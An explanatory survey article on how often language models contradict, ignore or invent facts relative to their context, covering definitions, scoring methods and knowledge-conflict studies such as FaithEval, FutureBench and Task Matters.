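# How often language models contradict or ignore the facts in their own context

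## What it means for a model to contradict or ignore its context

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. People then give it more text, such as a question, a contract to summarise or the results of a web search, and the model continues from there. Any fact in its reply can therefore come from the text it was just given or from patterns it learned in training. These two sources usually agree, or only one of them is relevant. Sometimes, though, the model gives an answer that contradicts a document it was given, or that has no basis in it, and the answer reads as fluently as a correct one. Measuring how often this happens requires a few definitions, because studies that seem to report the same rate often count different things.

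### Context and parametric knowledge

The *context* is the text a model is given when it answers: instructions, documents, the conversation so far, and the results of tools such as a search engine. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory" and gives its maximum size as one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. A token is a word or part of one, and a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The user writes only part of the context. An application built on a model may add notes from earlier conversations and its own instructions before the user's first message.

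*Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can output without being given a document. The name comes from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term for the knowledge those weights encode. Nobody can read facts directly from the weights, so researchers usually ask the model a question without any document and treat the reply as its parametric knowledge. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) defines the term this way and includes false replies, such as naming Paris as the capital of Italy.

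A model can draw on its context or its training because both the words in the context and the weights from training affect the probability it computes for each possible next token. If a prompt describes the grass as purple and ends with "The grass is", the context raises the probability of "purple" while training raises the probability of "green", and the model tends to produce the more probable word. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) ran this test in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, changing only how the prompt presented the claim. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, followed the context in 90% of cases when the prompt described the grass as "definitely purple" and in 14% when it presented purple as an unverified rumour.

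A model that copies a false statement from its prompt can still retain the true answer. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, selected questions that small models could answer either from memory or from a false statement in the prompt. When the statement sounded authoritative, the models copied it and almost never gave the true answer. The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to the models' internal state partway through the calculation. On one question set, this restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases for Google's Gemma 2 2B, but in only 25% for a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B. Both experiments used models of eight billion parameters or fewer, so they help explain how a model can switch from one answer to the other, but they don't measure how often this happens in current products.

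A model told to rely on a document can still draw on its memory, because the instruction is just more text in the context. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared the effects of the passage and the instruction on six models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the median, replacing the passage with an unrelated one lowered the log probability of the models' original answers about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction to use the passage.

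### Four failures in one contract

Suppose a bakery owner gives a model the bakery's oven maintenance contract and asks it some questions. The model gets four of the answers wrong.

| Question | In the contract | The model's answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the first payment due? | 15 March | 15 May | Contradiction |
| How long does the bakery have to pay later invoices? | 45 days | 30 days | Answer from memory |
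| What is the fee for ending the contract early? | No such fee | €500 | Fabrication |
| Does the contract renew automatically? | Yes, under clause 12 | The contract does not cover renewal | Omission |

The first two errors look alike to the bakery's owner because both answers contradict the contract, but the wrong values came from different sources. Thirty days is a common payment term that may well appear thousands of times in the model's training data. Training gives the model no similar reason to answer 15 May for a private contract, so a misreading is the more likely cause of that error. A researcher can check by asking the question again without the contract. If the model still answers 30 days, that value probably came from training.

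In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short lists of facts, some deliberately false, into sentences. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, although it was told to use only the listed facts and preserve every value. Cases this clear were a small share of the errors in the study, and overall the models were about as faithful to false lists as to true ones.

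The €500 fee is a *fabrication*, a specific value that the model presents as coming from the context when the context does not contain it. The model should have *abstained*, meaning it should have said that the contract does not contain the answer. Memory can also cause this failure, and the invented value may happen to be true. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the key information in a passage and counted how often models gave the correct answer anyway. All 39 models they tested did so to some degree.

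An *omission* is a failure to report or use a relevant fact in the context. In reply to a direct question, an omission is a wrong abstention, as with clause 12. In a summary, a reader who has not seen the contract cannot tell that anything is missing. Omission and fabrication tend to trade off. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on more examples of abstaining, the models invented fewer answers but declined more questions that the passage did answer.

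Other researchers classify errors differently. Kochelka and colleagues use six categories, one of which covers reversed relations, such as saying that the bakery maintains the firm's ovens when the firm maintains the bakery's. So a reader comparing two studies has to check what each one counted as an error.

### Faithful to the document, wrong about the world

*Context-faithfulness* is agreement between a model's output and its context, whether or not the context is true. If a contract says 15 March because of a typing error, but the parties agreed on 15 April, a model that answers "15 March" is faithful but wrong. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) makes the same distinction between two kinds of "hallucination", the field's usual word for false output. A factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts, and a faithfulness hallucination contradicts, ignores or fabricates information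 relative to the context.

A model can be good at answering from a supplied document and bad at answering from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 36% with the document and 57% from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% with the document and 31% from memory. Both are 2025 models and scores will have changed since, but the gap is a good reason not to use a model's score on factual questions to judge how well it uses a document.

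Faithfulness tests therefore reward answers that would be absurd in other settings. *FaithEval* (2024), a set of nearly 5,000 problems, takes its subtitle from a context in which the Moon is made of marshmallows. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, a faithful model replies "unknown" when the context lacks the answer, reports a conflict when the context contradicts itself, and follows the context when the context is false.

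Whether that last behaviour is desirable depends on the job. A lawyer asking what a contract provides wants its terms, however odd, but a doctor asking which treatment works better does not want a conclusion drawn from a corrupted trial report. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a medical test around this tension in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, pairing clinical questions with counterfactual evidence.

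A model can also answer correctly while ignoring the text it received, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out. When the context agrees with the model's parametric knowledge, you can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used. Many experiments therefore plant false statements in the context to create a *knowledge conflict*, a case in which the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. They report the *context-following rate*, the share of those conflicts in which the model gives the answer stated in the context.

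### Failures divided by opportunities

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and most of the confusion in this field comes from the denominator.

Suppose a company uses a model to fill in 1,000 fields from a stack of contracts. The contracts contain the value for 900 of the fields, and the model misreads 18 of those (2%). The contracts have no value for the other 100, and the model invents one for 25 of them (25%). Overall it makes 43 errors, or 4.3%. Someone who sees only the overall rate will badly underestimate the risk of error when a value is missing. The overall rate also depends on how many values are missing. If the contracts lacked values for half the fields, the same two error rates would produce 135 errors, or 13.5%.

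The share of questions that lack evidence can even change which model looks better. Zhang and colleagues asked every question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with the key information missing. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning mode on, answered 57% of the questions that lacked evidence and wrongly abstained on 2% of those that had it. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, answered 12% and wrongly abstained on 48%. If one question in ten lacks evidence, Qwen makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining on about 8% of questions and Olmo on 45%. If nine in ten lack evidence, Qwen makes the wrong choice on 51% and Olmo on 16%.

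*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model which refuses every question would score 100% on a measure that counts only invented answers, so a fabrication rate needs to be reported with the omission rate. Leaving refusals out of the denominator can also change how models rank, even in tests with no document. On the factual questions of Cheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of all questions correctly and its later GPT-5 answered 56%. But GPT-5 declined far more questions, and it got 64% of those it attempted right, compared with 58% for o3.

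A document can only contradict what a model would otherwise have answered, so the number of knowledge conflicts depends on the model as well as the documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found conflicts in 33% of the questions in one trivia collection for Llama 2 7B but in 15% for the stronger Mixtral 8x7B. On questions about news articles, the shares were 82% and 78%. A model with a low context-following rate may do little harm if conflicts seldom arise, and Augenstein reports that they are rare in the text that real search systems retrieve. Rates from planted conflicts are best read as how often a model makes the error when there is a conflict, not how often a user will encounter it.

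### Ways of scoring an answer

The easiest way to judge whether a model failed is to plant a known answer in its context and check whether its response matches. Lee and colleagues used passages in which a dataset's makers had replaced the correct name with another of the same type, and compared the model's responses with the replacements. *Exact match* requires an identical string. Looser versions, including the one Lee and colleagues used, give partial credit for shared words. Matching is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it works best for short answers, and a strict version marks "forty-five days" wrong when the expected answer is "45 days".

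Human annotators can check longer text by comparing the output with the source and marking what is missing, altered or added. This is slow, which limits how much they can cover. For example, Kochelka and colleagues collected about 102,000 outputs and annotated 648 by hand.

For the rest they used a *model judge*, a language model that scores or checks another model's output. What the resulting rate means depends on the judge's written criteria. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) includes a typical set, under which an answer fails if it contradicts the context or goes beyond it, and passes if it is grounded but incomplete. A summary that leaves out clause 12 would therefore pass. Kochelka and colleagues told their judge to penalise omissions, so the same summary would lose points. Judges also make errors, and in that study the measured penalty for false input was more than three times as large with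 one judge as with another.

Researchers and companies also use models to grade and check other models outside such studies, where both the answering model and the checking model can fail in any of the four ways. The checking model gets the question, the contract and the answer under review as its context. If it overlooks clause 12, it will reject a correct answer about renewal as an invention. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own parametric knowledge may bias its verdicts systematically. Two models trained on similar text may both lean towards 30 days, in which case the second is especially likely to miss that error when the first makes it.

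## Experiments in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training

Researchers who want to know whether an answer came from the context or from training have to make the two disagree. Real documents sometimes contradict a model by chance, but a researcher who writes a false one knows exactly what it contradicts. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with no document and record the answer. For example, when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, a model answers Germany.
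2. Write a passage that supports a different answer, such as one in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917.
3. Put the passage in the context and ask the question again.
4. Do the same for hundreds or thousands of questions, and count how often the model gives the passage's answer, its original answer or something else.

The Taiwan passage comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which formalised the problem. The paper's model still answered "Germany" when given that passage.

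It is hard to establish what a model learned in training because its answer may only be a guess, in which case a passage that disagrees with it contradicts very little. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each model for an answer and an explanation, then gave the explanation back to the model as if it were a document. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. After this and other checks, 7,947 of the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata, remained for ChatGPT.

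The count in the fourth step can also mislead. Longpre and colleagues report a *memorization ratio*, which ignores every answer that matches neither source:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + passage answers)

If a model gives the passage's answer to 50 questions out of 100, its original answer to 20 and something else to 30, its context-following rate is 50% and its memorization ratio is 20/70, or 29%. Subtracting that ratio from 100% gives 71%, which greatly overstates how often the model followed the passage.

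### Edited passages and newly written ones

The two best-known early studies seem to give opposite results. Longpre and colleagues made their false passages by *entity substitution*, in which software replaced every mention of the answer in a real passage with another name of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They tested T5, a Google model they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and counted only questions it had answered correctly from the unedited text.

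T5 rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases when fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and in up to 75% when fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Many of its other answers matched neither the original nor the substituted answer.

Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2023, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer instead of editing an existing one. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website and mentions the royal palace there. A second program checked that each passage supported its answer. The models then chose between their original answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

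When its only evidence was a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA. This means that when it gave either its memorized answer or the passage's, it gave the passage's about 96% of the time.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares that 96% with a figure of 47% for the earlier study. It describes the 47% as the share of cases in which seven models ignored the document. Neither number represents its study well. Longpre and colleagues' main results vary too much for a single rate to be useful. For T5 trained on Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there.

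The 96% figure is for one model on one set of questions. Across all eight models, Xie and colleagues found memorization ratios of 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA and 2.6% to 44.9% on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Still, most of the 2023 models usually followed a well-written false passage, while T5 often failed to follow an edited one.

### Five newer models and a single false sentence

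*Three Regimes* (May 2026) tries to explain the difference and adds new measurements. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. Each false document was one confident sentence, such as one saying that David Nutter directed a film actually made by Gus Trikonis.

The main experiment used 8,970 calls to five models. Each model answered every question with no document, then with the false sentence placed before the question. In a third version, the same message also reminded the model of its earlier answer. In a fourth, the model's own answer appeared as its previous reply in a conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence. Another 1,000 calls, on 100 of the questions, tested two different instructions. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false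 sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Same, least-viewed subjects | Same, most-viewed subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
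| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Every model followed the contradicting sentence less often when the conversation included its own original answer. DeepSeek's drop looks the largest, but in that version it kept its original answer only about 21% of the time, and about a quarter of its replies matched neither that answer nor the sentence.

A reminder in the same message had much less effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude, which still followed the sentence 98.2% and 94.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a real earlier turn, but not a reminder, makes these models weigh their own knowledge against the document.

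That explanation may be right, but in the conversation version the user also says "New source disagrees" before giving the sentence, and none of the other versions includes those words. A model told that two sources disagree might pay more attention to the new one even if it had never answered before. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier answer from the effect of the announcement.

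The models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when its subject was more popular. In the conversation version, Claude followed it for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. In a regression, each near-tripling of page views (one unit on a natural-log scale) cut the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. For Gemini the effect was small, and it stopped being statistically significant when the analysis counted "neither" as a separate outcome.

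Jeripity Venkata used page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. The study also counted the edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, in case frequently revised facts were easier to override, but found no effect. However, those counts cover the whole entry, so most of the edits may have been unrelated to the fact in question.

Popularity might matter for a simpler reason, which is that a model may only have been guessing about an obscure film before it saw the false sentence. With no document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. Xie and colleagues used a check to remove guesses, but this study had no equivalent. Jeripity Venkata lists whether the first answer was correct among the factors that the main regression left out.

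The discussion section also misstates how often GPT-5.5 follows false context about well-known facts. It gives the rate as 94.6%, but in the results that is the rate for obscure facts, and the rate for well-known facts is 71.0%.

Changing the task wording had an even larger effect on most models. All five followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it in fewer than 8% of cases, but DeepSeek still did so in 70.8%. This second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the two instructions differed in more than which source to use.

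### How much coherence explains

*Three Regimes* attributes the disagreement between the early studies to *coherence*, meaning how well the parts of a passage fit together. Replacing a name leaves details that still point to the original. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, used the same technique to build a training set of 99,094 examples. In one passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Amritsar White Sox also appear, because the software replaced every "Chicago". The automated checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one is gone, but don't test whether the passage makes sense.

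The best evidence for this explanation comes from Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of passage on the same models. The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, often kept their original answers when given edited passages but mostly switched to the passage's answer when it was newly written. For example, when an edited passage named London as the capital of the USA and later mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. However, the new passages also contained invented support, such as the government website in the Néma example, so the two kinds differed in more than coherence.

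Coherence can't fully explain the 2021 result. Longpre and colleagues used the same editing method throughout, yet the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new ones with unfamiliar answers. When they trained T5 on edited passages as well as real ones, the first ratio fell to 2.6%, even though the test passages were no more coherent than before.

T5 relied on memory more when its training passages were less relevant to the questions. That makes sense, because training does little to reinforce the use of passages that are often useless. Part of the disagreement between the findings therefore comes from comparing a small model trained for one task in 2021 with general chat models from 2023.

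Models do not always adopt a false answer from a fluent passage, either. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models full passages written like news reports and allowed them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and 92.0% of questions about later events. It could already answer many of the earlier questions but few of the later ones, so the difference fits the popularity effect in *Three Regimes* better than it fits an effect of coherence.

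Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not testing coherence directly. A single sentence has no surrounding details to contradict it, but it also offers no evidence, so it resembles neither kind of passage in the early studies. Recent models almost always agreed with the sentence, which suggests that they don't need an elaborate argument before they repeat a false claim. This result is a poor guide to how models behave when the claim appears in a forty-page contract with other clauses that bear on it.

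Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two texts, one supporting its original answer and one supporting an opposing answer. ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when the text supporting it was a full passage, and 18.8% of the time when that text was a one-line statement.

Scoring is another weak point of *Three Regimes*, which searched each reply for words from the expected answers and ignored any word shorter than six letters. This can miss short surnames. A reply that quotes the document and then corrects it contains both answers, so word matching can credit the wrong one. Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice answers to avoid this problem. *Three Regimes* has one author and reports no human check of the scoring.

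A few misread replies could not produce a drop from 99.1% to 85.1%, or from 100% to 7.6%, unless they were concentrated in one version of the test. The smaller gaps deserve more caution. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, because the software picked the wrong names at random. One named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, though he died decades before the series began in 2008. A model that rejects such a sentence may be responding to the dates rather than to a firm memory of who the director was. Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had rejected the lone sentence, and the popularity effect for that model shrank but did not disappear.

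### FaithEval and other kinds of faulty document

*FaithEval*, which Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests 18 models released up to September 2024 on three kinds of faulty context, including false documents. Every prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided.

| Type of context | Problems | How the researchers made it | Faithful answer |
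|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | about 2,400 | A language model rewrote a passage to remove the evidence for the answer | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | about 1,500 | The original passage, plus a rewritten copy that supports a different answer | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | about 1,000 | A language model wrote several paragraphs in support of a false answer to a school science question | The false answer |

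Only the counterfactual problems are knowledge conflicts in the sense used so far. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the underlying science questions with no context. When it was given a passage that supported a different answer, such as that wood is magnetic, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the same problems, so the passages were clear enough to answer from.

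This result fits poorly with the coherence explanation. GPT-4o failed to follow about half of the passages, even though they were fluent, ran to several paragraphs, and came with an instruction to use nothing else. In *Three Regimes*, a similar instruction and a single sentence produced essentially complete agreement.

Common knowledge may be harder to override than film trivia. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, common-sense facts or leading questions. The models in the two studies also differ in age, and the multiple-choice format of *FaithEval* listed the true answer among the options. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same models, so it isn't clear which matters most.

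The unanswerable problems test whether models make up answers. Accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages, although the prompt told the models to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the largest drop. It answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but abstained on only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. Comparing models on ordinary reading tests would not have revealed this weakness. Asking the models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best score was still only 71.8%.

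The models differed even more on inconsistent contexts. OpenAI's GPT-4 models noticed the conflict in 89% of cases on average, and the Phi-3 models in about 6%. The difficulty was in noticing that two passages disagreed, not in reading the rewritten ones. Cohere's Command R, for example, scored 88% on the rewritten passages when they appeared alone and 81% on the originals.

Telling the models to look for conflicts lowered their accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

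These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier, and should not stand in for current ones.

### What planted conflicts can and cannot measure

Researchers can plant a conflict in a document to find out what causes a model's answer. If they change one name in a passage and nothing else, and the answer changes with it, the name caused the change. They can test the effects of instructions and of a subject's popularity the same way, but only if nothing else differs between the versions, so the extra words in the *Three Regimes* conversation matter.

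These experiments can't measure how often real documents contradict what a model learned in training, because the researchers put a conflict in every question. They also can't show how often following the document would be a mistake. Most of them use deliberately false passages, so a model that follows the passage gives a wrong answer about the world. Real documents often disagree with a model because they are newer or more specific, and then the model should follow them.

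When a model's original answer was wrong, the opposing passage in Xie and colleagues' data usually gave the right one. For example, one model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The 96% for ChatGPT therefore includes both cases in which the document misled the model and cases in which it corrected an error.

Counting real conflicts takes much more work. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), researchers collected questions that seemed likely to produce disagreement and took the top ten Google results for each. Because those results might not actually disagree, annotators read the pages and labelled the type of conflict, if any. These labels only cover disagreement between sources. To count how often the pages contradict what a particular model learned, researchers would also have to ask that model every question without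 the pages, and repeat this for each new model.

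## Experiments that vary the instruction or add a rival document

How often a model follows its context depends on both the model and the instruction, as Jeripity Venkata showed by telling models to use only the document or only their own knowledge. Few real instructions are that blunt. For example, a company may ask its search assistant to check its sources and to base its answers on them. These requests conflict when a source is wrong, and the model may follow the second and neglect the first.

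### Asking a model to check a false passage

Lai and Huang tested this kind of instruction with FutureBench, a set of 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length: one that supports the correct answer, one that supports a planted false answer and one that lacks the answer. The researchers also asked every question with no passage, to find out which ones each model could already answer correctly. They ran six models, the newest being GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

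Three of their prompts matter most here:

- The *both-sources prompt* lets the model use the passage and its own knowledge, and warns that the passage may be wrong. If the two disagree, the model should give the answer it believes is correct.
- The *checking prompt* asks the model to verify that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it isn't. It also makes the passage the "primary basis" for the decision.
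- The *warning prompt* describes the passage as possibly "deliberately misleading" and gives the model's own knowledge priority.

The table covers events before the models' training cutoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the sixth model, was unavailable for this part. The warning column combines the rates that Lai and Huang report separately for questions each model could already answer and for those it could not.

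| Model | False answers adopted: both sources | Checking | Warning | True passages answered correctly: both sources | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 53% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

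Every model accepted more false answers under the checking prompt, even though it sounds like the safest of the three. One question asked whom Joe Biden had picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra with no passage, and again with a false passage and the both-sources prompt. Under the checking prompt, it gave the passage's answer, Julian Castro. Across 1,825 questions, switching from the both-sources prompt to the checking prompt moved o4-mini to the planted answer 976 times and away from it six times. In 707 of the 976 cases, its earlier answer had been correct.

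The check failed because the model was asked to judge whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent with itself, and a fluent news report that names the wrong person can be all three. The model could detect the error only from its own knowledge, which the prompt limited to catching "obvious contradictions".

To separate the effect of the check from that of the priority rule, Lai and Huang added a prompt that favoured the passage without asking for a check. They compared it with the other prompts on 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026. In all five models that they ran on every prompt, favouring the passage raised adoption of false answers, and the checking prompt lowered it again by varying amounts. For Llama 4 Maverick, adoption was 90.7% with both sources, 96.7% with the passage favoured and 79.2% with the check. For o4-mini, the corresponding rates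 were 82.3%, 97.3% and 95.6%. The check therefore helps somewhat, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the prompts also differ in wording and in when they tell the model to abstain.

### What the check cost when the passage was true

On the same pre-cutoff questions, accuracy on true passages fell by 18 to 30 percentage points under the stricter checking prompt, mostly because the models abstained. Under the both-sources prompt, GPT-5.1 had answered 958 questions correctly whether it was given the true passage or the false one. Under the checking prompt, it accepted the false passage and declined to answer from the true one on 186 of those questions.

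That pattern is hard to explain as caution, but flaws in the passages may partly explain it. Five quite different models all ended up between 56% and 66%, which could mean that about a third of the true passages support their answers poorly. The automated check on each passage only looked for the answer's words. A model could fill a gap from memory under the both-sources prompt, but had to abstain under the checking prompt. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of its grades, but Lai and Huang collected no human judgements.

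The results were different for events after the training cutoffs, about which the models could answer at most 10% of questions without a passage. With the checking prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick adopted fewer false answers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini changed little, adopting more than 91% of false answers with or without it, and o4-mini's rate rose from 80.5% to 94.2%. Claude's rate fell from 71.6% to 60.9%, but it rarely gave the correct answer instead, since a model that knows nothing about an event can't correct a false passage. It abstained on 243 of the 247 questions on which it stopped giving the false answer. Its accuracy on true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

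The warning prompt worked much better on the earlier events. GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to the planted one on 552 questions under the checking prompt, and the warning prompt restored the correct answer on 546. Across the five models, it restored 82.5% to 98.9% of such answers, and accuracy on true passages stayed within one point of its level under the both-sources prompt. So the models still had the knowledge, and the checking prompt had kept them from using it.

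The warning did far less for o4-mini on the 902 latest questions. The model still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, and its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points. FutureBench also favours memory because it asks about dated events, whose answers don't change. It therefore provides little evidence of how models handle a document that correctly updates a price or a rule they learned years ago. In that case, it would be bad advice to warn the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge is probably wrong.

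### The same conflict in different tasks

*Task Matters*, by three researchers at Johns Hopkins University, varies the task as well as the instruction. The researchers started with questions on which real sources disagree, such as whether most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing or in fields like IT and medicine. They asked each model about both answers in several ways and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one and rejected the other.

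The model then received one of several passages. Some agreed with its answer. Others plausibly contradicted it, and these came from the original sources, so the model's answer may have been wrong. GPT-4o rewrote a third group to defy common knowledge or logic. In an example from the rewriting instructions, the US Navy adopts a torpedo in 1752.

The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B show how much the task affects the model's scores. The copying row gives partial credit for overlap with an accepted sentence, and the other rows give the share of multiple-choice questions the model got exactly right.

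| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Answer only from own knowledge | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

The conflict hardly hurt performance on copying but badly hurt it on the other two tasks, in opposite ways. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was correct made the model better at answering from the passage and almost unable to ignore it.

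GPT-5.2, the only recent commercial model in the study, had the same difficulty. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its own knowledge. When told to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. In this second task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the one the model had accepted earlier, which isn't necessarily true.

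These losses seem to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models told to use only the document follow a lone false sentence essentially every time. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. When a sentence names a film's director and the question asks who directed it, a model has to do little more than copy, and copying was easy here too. GPT-5.2, by contrast, had to work out an answer from a passage, write an explanation and pick from four options, one of which was its original answer. The filter also screened out guesses, which Jeripity Venkata's study did not do. Nobody has run both designs on the same model, so this explanation is untested.

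Stronger wording does not reliably help. The researchers tested two small models with three versions of the instructions, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral 7B's average score across the tasks rose from 45.7% with the weakest wording to 49.5% with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%.

### When two documents disagree

Most search-based applications give a model several documents at once, and these can contradict each other as well as the model's own knowledge. *Task Matters* tested a version of this by giving the model one passage that agreed with its knowledge and one that contradicted it, then asking it to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6% when it was implausible.

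Those scores include partial credit, so they are less impressive than they look. Under the usual formula, a model that picks only one of the two correct options gets 67%. When the researchers required exactly the right pair, four of the five smaller models succeeded at most 1.3% of the time with a plausible contradiction. For the bakery owner, that would be like asking about payment terms when the contract and a later amendment disagree, and hearing about only one of them.

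Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied such disagreements in more detail. Their September 2026 paper has 5,781 examples and tests seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In half of the six categories of conflict, there is a correct answer to find:

- *Misinformation:* some of the documents are false. The best model, GPT-5, answered 61.5% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.6%.
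- *Temporal:* each document was true at a different time, and the question asks about a particular year. GPT-5 again did best, with 68.0%.
- *Inferential:* the conflict appears only after combining several statements. No model reached 45%.

The remaining categories call for a balanced summary, for example when two people share a name or when sources take opposing views on a policy. To score balance, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each document contributed to the summary. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, different subsets of the documents and calculated the average log probability per token of the finished summary, *v*(*S*), for each subset *S*. A document's contribution is the average of

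*v*(*S* with the document) − *v*(*S* without it)

over all the orders in which the documents could have been added. Economists know this average as the Shapley value. The researchers set negative contributions to zero and converted the rest to shares.

The first document had the largest share of the summaries in all seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries about people with the same name, it accounted for 69.0%, compared with roughly a third under an even split. Its share was 38.4% for documents that differ in their level of detail, about twice an even split, and 35.0% for those with opposing views, about one and a half times an even split.

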